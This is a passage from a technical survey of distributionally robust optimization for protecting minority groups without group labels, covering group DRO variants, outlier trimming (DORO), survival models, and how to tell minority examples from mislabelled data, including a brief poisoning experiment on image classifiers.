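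*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training prompts by difficulty and optimises for the worst group. This needs no demographic labels, but a minority benefits only if its prompts are among the hard ones.

*ProME* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) infers groups during training instead of beforehand. It measures how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class, and splits the data at the median. Training then penalises the model if the same classifier does not suit both halves. Among methods with the same access to group labels, *ProME* raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%.

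The method of Wang and colleagues avoids group labels only in the main training stage. Afterwards it uses group-labelled validation data to refit the final layer and to choose between versions of the model. Its theoretical bound covers the two inferred halves, and extends to a true group only if that group's distribution is close to that of one half. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 1.2% of the data, so it can make up at most about 2.3% of a half. If its images differ clearly from the rest, the total variation distance between the group and either half is at least 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. For such a small group, the evidence for the method therefore comes from its test results, not the bound.

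### Allowing only the inputs to shift

Another restriction needs no groups at all. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) lets the mix of inputs change but keeps the distribution of outcomes for each input fixed. All examples with the same input $X$ then have the same weight, and the worst case is the CVaR of the conditional risk:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\frac1\alpha\,E\big[\big(E[\ell\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\big]+\eta\Big\}.$$

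The inner expectation averages out the part of the loss that the input cannot predict. The paper illustrates this with a linear regression on data that is noisier on one side. Ordinary CVaR concentrates on the noisy side, where high losses are common by chance. The best model for both sides has similar expected losses on each.

Most inputs occur only once in a dataset, so a developer cannot measure the conditional risk directly, and the paper minimises upper bounds on it instead. The approach assumes that a minority differs from everyone else in its inputs. If two groups have the same inputs but different outcomes, no allowed reweighting can favour one of them.

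The restriction does not help if the input fully determines the outcome, as it nearly does for photographs of birds, because the conditional risk is then just the loss. If a model is flexible enough to make the best prediction for every input, that prediction is best under any mix of inputs, so robust and average-loss training again have a common solution. The method is useful for simpler models and noisy outcomes.

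### Sets that go beyond reweighting

A few examples may not represent a minority group well, and group DRO cannot add the cases they miss because it only reweights the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) addresses this problem by placing a Wasserstein ball around each group, while still letting the group shares vary freely as group DRO does. When computing the worst case, the method can move each example a limited distance in the network's last hidden layer but cannot change its label.

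The limit on how far a group's training examples can be moved is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. It is about eight times larger for a group of 56 examples than for one of 3,500. Fitting the original examples no longer brings the objective to zero, because the network must fit the moved ones too. Jo and colleagues report strong results when the minority's test examples differ from its training examples, a setting where existing robust methods failed consistently. Their method needs a group label for every training example.

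Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, use no group labels. They describe the data by a set of Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs, recorded separately for each class. Their method, SPECTRE, considers every distribution that roughly preserves the average of each feature. For a feature $\phi$ the allowed deviation is

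$$\lambda_0\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}{N}},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a setting to tune. The set includes distributions with inputs that never occurred in the training data. Its constraints also make it possible to minimise the worst-case 0-1 loss directly, without a surrogate. The result of Hu and colleagues does not apply, because the worst case cannot put all its weight on scattered errors if doing so would move the feature averages too far.

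On US census survey data from 20 states, SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy and the smallest spread between states, even compared with methods that use group labels. The data are all tabular and of one kind, so the results do not show how well SPECTRE would work on images or text.

The size of the set also matters. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a distribution with chi-squared divergence $D$ can move the average of a feature by at most $\sqrt D$ standard deviations. Setting $\lambda_0=\sqrt{N(1/\alpha-1)}$ therefore always includes every group with a share of $\alpha$ or more, but the set then contains the whole chi-squared ball of radius $1/\alpha-1$, so it is at least as pessimistic as that ball. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.2$, this $\lambda_0$ is 200. A smaller $\lambda_0$ avoids some of the pessimism, but it may exclude the distribution of a minority whose features differ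 strongly from the average.

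## Can it tell a minority group from mislabelled data?

An example can have a high loss because the model works poorly for people like the one it describes, or because its label is wrong. Classical robust statistics treats extreme values as likely errors. A trimmed mean, for instance, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. The chi-squared objective instead moves weight towards the highest losses. Hashimoto and colleagues said their work left two large questions open. One was whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, since an adversary can easily create high-loss examples that resemble a minority group.

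Suppose that a labelling error raises one of the majority's losses in the ten-loss example from 0 to 20. At $r=4$ the threshold falls from 2.845 to 1.350, and the worst-case weights change as follows:

| Loss after the error | 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Mislabelled | Minority | Majority | Minority | Majority | Majority |
| Weight before | 0 | 6.22 | 3.33 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
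| Weight after | 6.84 | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0 |

The mislabelled example now has 68% of the probability. The minority's share drops from 67% to 19.5%, slightly less than the 20% it has in average-loss training. If the mislabelled example's loss grew without limit, the minority's share would fall to 6.7%.

As with classification errors under the 0-1 loss, 1% of the data can receive 21% of the weight at $r=4$, whereas CVaR at the matching level of 0.2 would limit it to 5%. The chi-squared ball gives very small groups extra weight, which helps when those groups are real but makes the objective more sensitive to labelling errors.

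### Dropping the highest losses first

In 2021 Zhai and colleagues applied robust training to large real datasets and found that it did relatively poorly and was very unstable. They identified outliers as one direct cause and proposed a remedy called DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization. It assumes that the training data mix a clean distribution $P$ with a small share $\epsilon$ of arbitrary outliers:

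$$P_{\mathrm{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\tilde P.$$

Nobody knows which part is clean, so DORO considers every distribution $P'$ that could make up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the training data. Its objective is the lowest robust risk among them:

$$\inf_{P'}\Big\{\sup_{Q:\,D(Q\|P')\le r}E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;:\;P_{\mathrm{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon\tilde P'\text{ for some }\tilde P'\Big\}.$$

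For a fixed model, the lowest value comes from discarding the highest losses. Each training step therefore needs only one addition to the usual mini-batch method:

1. Draw $n$ examples and compute their losses.
2. Drop the $\epsilon n$ examples with the highest losses, rounding down.
3. Find the worst-case weights for the remaining examples.
4. Take a gradient step on their weighted loss.

With $\epsilon=0.01$, a batch needs at least 100 examples for the second step to drop anything.

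Dropping one of the ten losses ($\epsilon=0.1$) shows what the method gains and what it risks:

| Data | Objective at $r=4$ | Mislabelled share | Minority share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Chi-squared | | 67% | 4.58 |
| One error | Chi-squared | 68% | 19.5% | 14.98 |
| One error | DORO | 0 | 67% | 4.67 |
| Clean | DORO | | 33% | 3.67 |

DORO restores the minority's share when the data contain the error. On clean data it discards the minority example with a loss of 5, and the minority's share is half as large. A minority that makes up less than $\epsilon$ of the data can disappear from training if its losses are the highest.

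The main theorem assumes that losses are non-negative and that the clean losses have a bounded moment of order $2k$, so that $E_P[\ell^{2k}]\le\sigma^{2k}$. It compares the model that minimises the DORO objective with the best possible model, judging both by their robust risk on clean data. The excess is at most of order

$$\sigma\,\epsilon^{1-\frac{1}{2k}}\ \text{ for CVaR},\qquad \sigma\,\epsilon^{\frac12-\frac{1}{2k}}\ \text{ for the chi-squared ball, if } k>1.$$

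The error arises because trimming may remove genuine high losses. The moment condition limits how much those losses can matter. With 1% outliers and $k=2$, the two powers of $\epsilon$ are about 0.03 and, for the chi-squared ball, 0.32, so the chi-squared guarantee is much weaker.

Adding an error term of the same order to the DORO objective gives an upper bound on the risk of any group large enough for the ball to cover. Without that term, the objective can be lower than the group's risk, as in the last row of the table, where the objective is 3.67 and the minority's risk is 4.

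Zhai and colleagues tested the method on criminal reoffending (COMPAS), blond hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA) and toxic comments (CivilComments). *Contextures* (2025), which restates the results, gives these test accuracies:

| Dataset | Chi-squared DORO, average | Chi-squared DORO, worst group | CVaR-DORO, average | CVaR-DORO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.6% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
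| CelebA | 82.2% | 68.3% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 90.1% | 67.2% | 90.5% | 68.0% |

Both versions had higher worst-group accuracy than the same objective without trimming. Trimming also made training steadier, but worst-group accuracy still varied with a standard deviation of 13.0 points for the chi-squared version and 16.8 for CVaR, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

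Zhai and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ for the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. The gains vanished when they selected models without those labels, and *Contextures* calls such selection extremely hard. Because DORO still depended on group labels, it did not fully answer the question that Hashimoto and colleagues had raised.

### Newer outlier-robust methods

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend trimming to models that predict how long patients will survive. For ordinary losses, CVaR-DORO is a special case of their objective. The standard loss for survival models, the Cox loss, compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that time. One patient's weight therefore affects other patients' losses, so sorting patients by loss no longer shows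 whom to drop. Their algorithm alternates between raising the weights that increase the loss, lowering the caps on the patients who contribute most to the worst case, and adjusting the model.

They corrupted the training data by giving the 2% of patients with the highest predicted risk (5% for neural networks) new survival times that contradicted the predictions. The next table shows the C-index for the worst of four groups. The C-index is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. METABRIC contains breast cancer patients, and FLC comes from a study of blood proteins in the general population.

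| Method | METABRIC, linear | METABRIC, neural | FLC, linear | FLC, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox model | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.623 |
| Outlier-robust Cox model | 0.562 | 0.545 | 0.611 | 0.602 |
| Chi-squared | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.626 | 0.624 |
| Trimming, then worst case | 0.613 | 0.585 | 0.631 | 0.630 |

The new method did best throughout, and Kim and colleagues chose its settings without group labels, using the average of the highest losses on validation data. Its gains on FLC were much smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.03 to 0.04), and its predicted survival probabilities there were less accurate than the standard model's. Chi-squared training also beat the standard model in all four columns despite the outliers, so a few errors do not always cancel its benefit. In a separate simulation with 2% outliers, however, its accuracy fluctuated widely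 during training.

These tests favour trimming, because the researchers created errors that contradict the model's predictions and so tend to have high losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) allows an adversary to inspect the data and replace any share $\epsilon$ of it. Li and colleagues criticise DORO because its theorem concerns the exact minimiser, which the algorithm is not guaranteed to get close to. They add that the theorem rests on unconventional assumptions and does not recover the classical guarantees for outliers when the distribution does not shift.

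Their own method uses a Wasserstein ball, which for many linear models amounts to a penalty on the size of the parameters. At each step, an algorithm from robust statistics estimates the average needed for the update while limiting the influence of corrupted inputs. The method runs efficiently, and its error is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ if the clean inputs have bounded variance. It applies only to linear-type models with convex losses that grow at a limited rate. Like other methods based on such a penalty, it does little to protect a small group.

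*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that protects groups, with proven guarantees for learning a single neuron when label noise is arbitrary. The method needs a group label for each example.

### Identical losses with different causes

Better trimming cannot remove the basic ambiguity, because a minority group and mislabelled records can produce identical data. For example, a model might predict a single number $\theta$ for everyone with squared loss, using either of two datasets that record the value 0 for 900 people and 1 for another 100. In the first, those 100 people really have the value 1 and form a minority. In the second, everyone's true value is 0 and 100 records are wrong.

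The two datasets have the same losses at every $\theta$, so any method that sees only losses must treat them alike. Yet they call for different predictions:

| Prediction | Highest group risk if the minority is real | True risk if the records are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best predictions are 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Predicting 0.375 is 0.14 worse than the best in both cases, and any other prediction is more than 0.14 worse in at least one. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help. Zhai and colleagues use a similar argument to prove a lower limit on the error, with the same high losses coming from clean data in one case and from outliers in the other.

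Mislabelled examples can be even harder for a model to fit than minority examples. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who flips the labels of examples from the group that a model predicts most confidently. They prove that, under certain conditions, the flipped examples usually have higher losses than examples from any genuine group. For this to hold at least 95% of the time, their theorem requires the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities within each group to be at most 8% of the gap between the group means. Trimming would work well here only if the developer knew how many examples to drop.

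In one set of experiments, researchers gave 1% of the training images a wrong label and a trigger pattern, so that the model would learn to misclassify any image with that pattern. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first model misclassifies, selected 98.5% of these corrupted images for extra weight on Waterbirds. It also selected 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, the smallest genuine group, but only 5.0% of the images from the common groups. On CelebA, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the corrupted images from being selected.

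Filtering out suspicious examples caused the opposite problem, because the filter also removed minority examples. On a tenth of CelebA, a model trained with a defence that removes outliers had a worst-group accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped the defence from removing minority examples. Combining the defence with Just Train Twice did not solve either problem, since a filter strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority examples and a weaker one left enough corrupted images for the attack to succeed.

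### Information that can separate them

The inputs can help distinguish a minority group from mislabelled data if members of the minority resemble one another and errors are scattered. Suppose the records in the two datasets above also include each person's region, which the model does not use. A minority is the more likely explanation if all 100 people with the value 1 live in one region, and errors are more plausible if those people are spread evenly across regions. Methods that reweight whole clusters rely on this difference, which disappears when the errors affect one group, for instance when annotators misunderstand a dialect.

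A second label is more direct evidence. Suppose there are two possible labels, and half of the high-loss examples are genuine minority cases while the other half are mislabelled. If a second annotator makes independent errors 5% of the time, 95% of the examples where the two annotators agree will be genuine minority cases. A developer needs to relabel only the high-loss examples, which keeps the cost down. But annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong label.

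How an example's loss changes during training may also help tell the two apart. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that mislabelled examples have erratic losses, while minority examples have consistently high ones. Its method, which gives extra weight to high losses, outperformed random reweighting on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 10% and 20% of the labels corrupted. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the tests used data from outside the training distribution rather than minority groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues are less optimistic, pointing out that different measures of difficulty, such as the loss and how late a model learns an example, are strongly correlated.

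The most promising results come from small samples with carefully checked labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training example's weight affects performance on a small set with group labels. Almost all mislabelled minority examples received a weight near zero, while most correctly labelled ones received more weight than majority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong.

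Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, set the weights without using losses. They build a reference distribution from a checked validation set, with extra weight on minority groups. Within each class, they then match the training data to that distribution so that the total squared distance between matched images, measured in a pretrained network's features, is as small as possible. Each training example gets a score $f_i$, which measures how much this total would rise if the example had more weight. Its training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. A mislabelled landbird in the waterbird class tends to be far from the checked waterbirds, so it gets little weight.

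Jo and colleagues report that their method has higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, whether label errors are random or concentrated in minority groups. Earlier studies they cite suggest that many methods for data with misleading clues can do much worse when there are label errors, even if group labels are available.

Both methods require a developer to know which groups to check. A small random sample may also miss the relevant group. If the group makes up 1% of the population, 37% of random samples of 100 people contain none of its members. The developer therefore has to look for minority examples deliberately, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues warn that collecting enough correctly labelled examples may be difficult.
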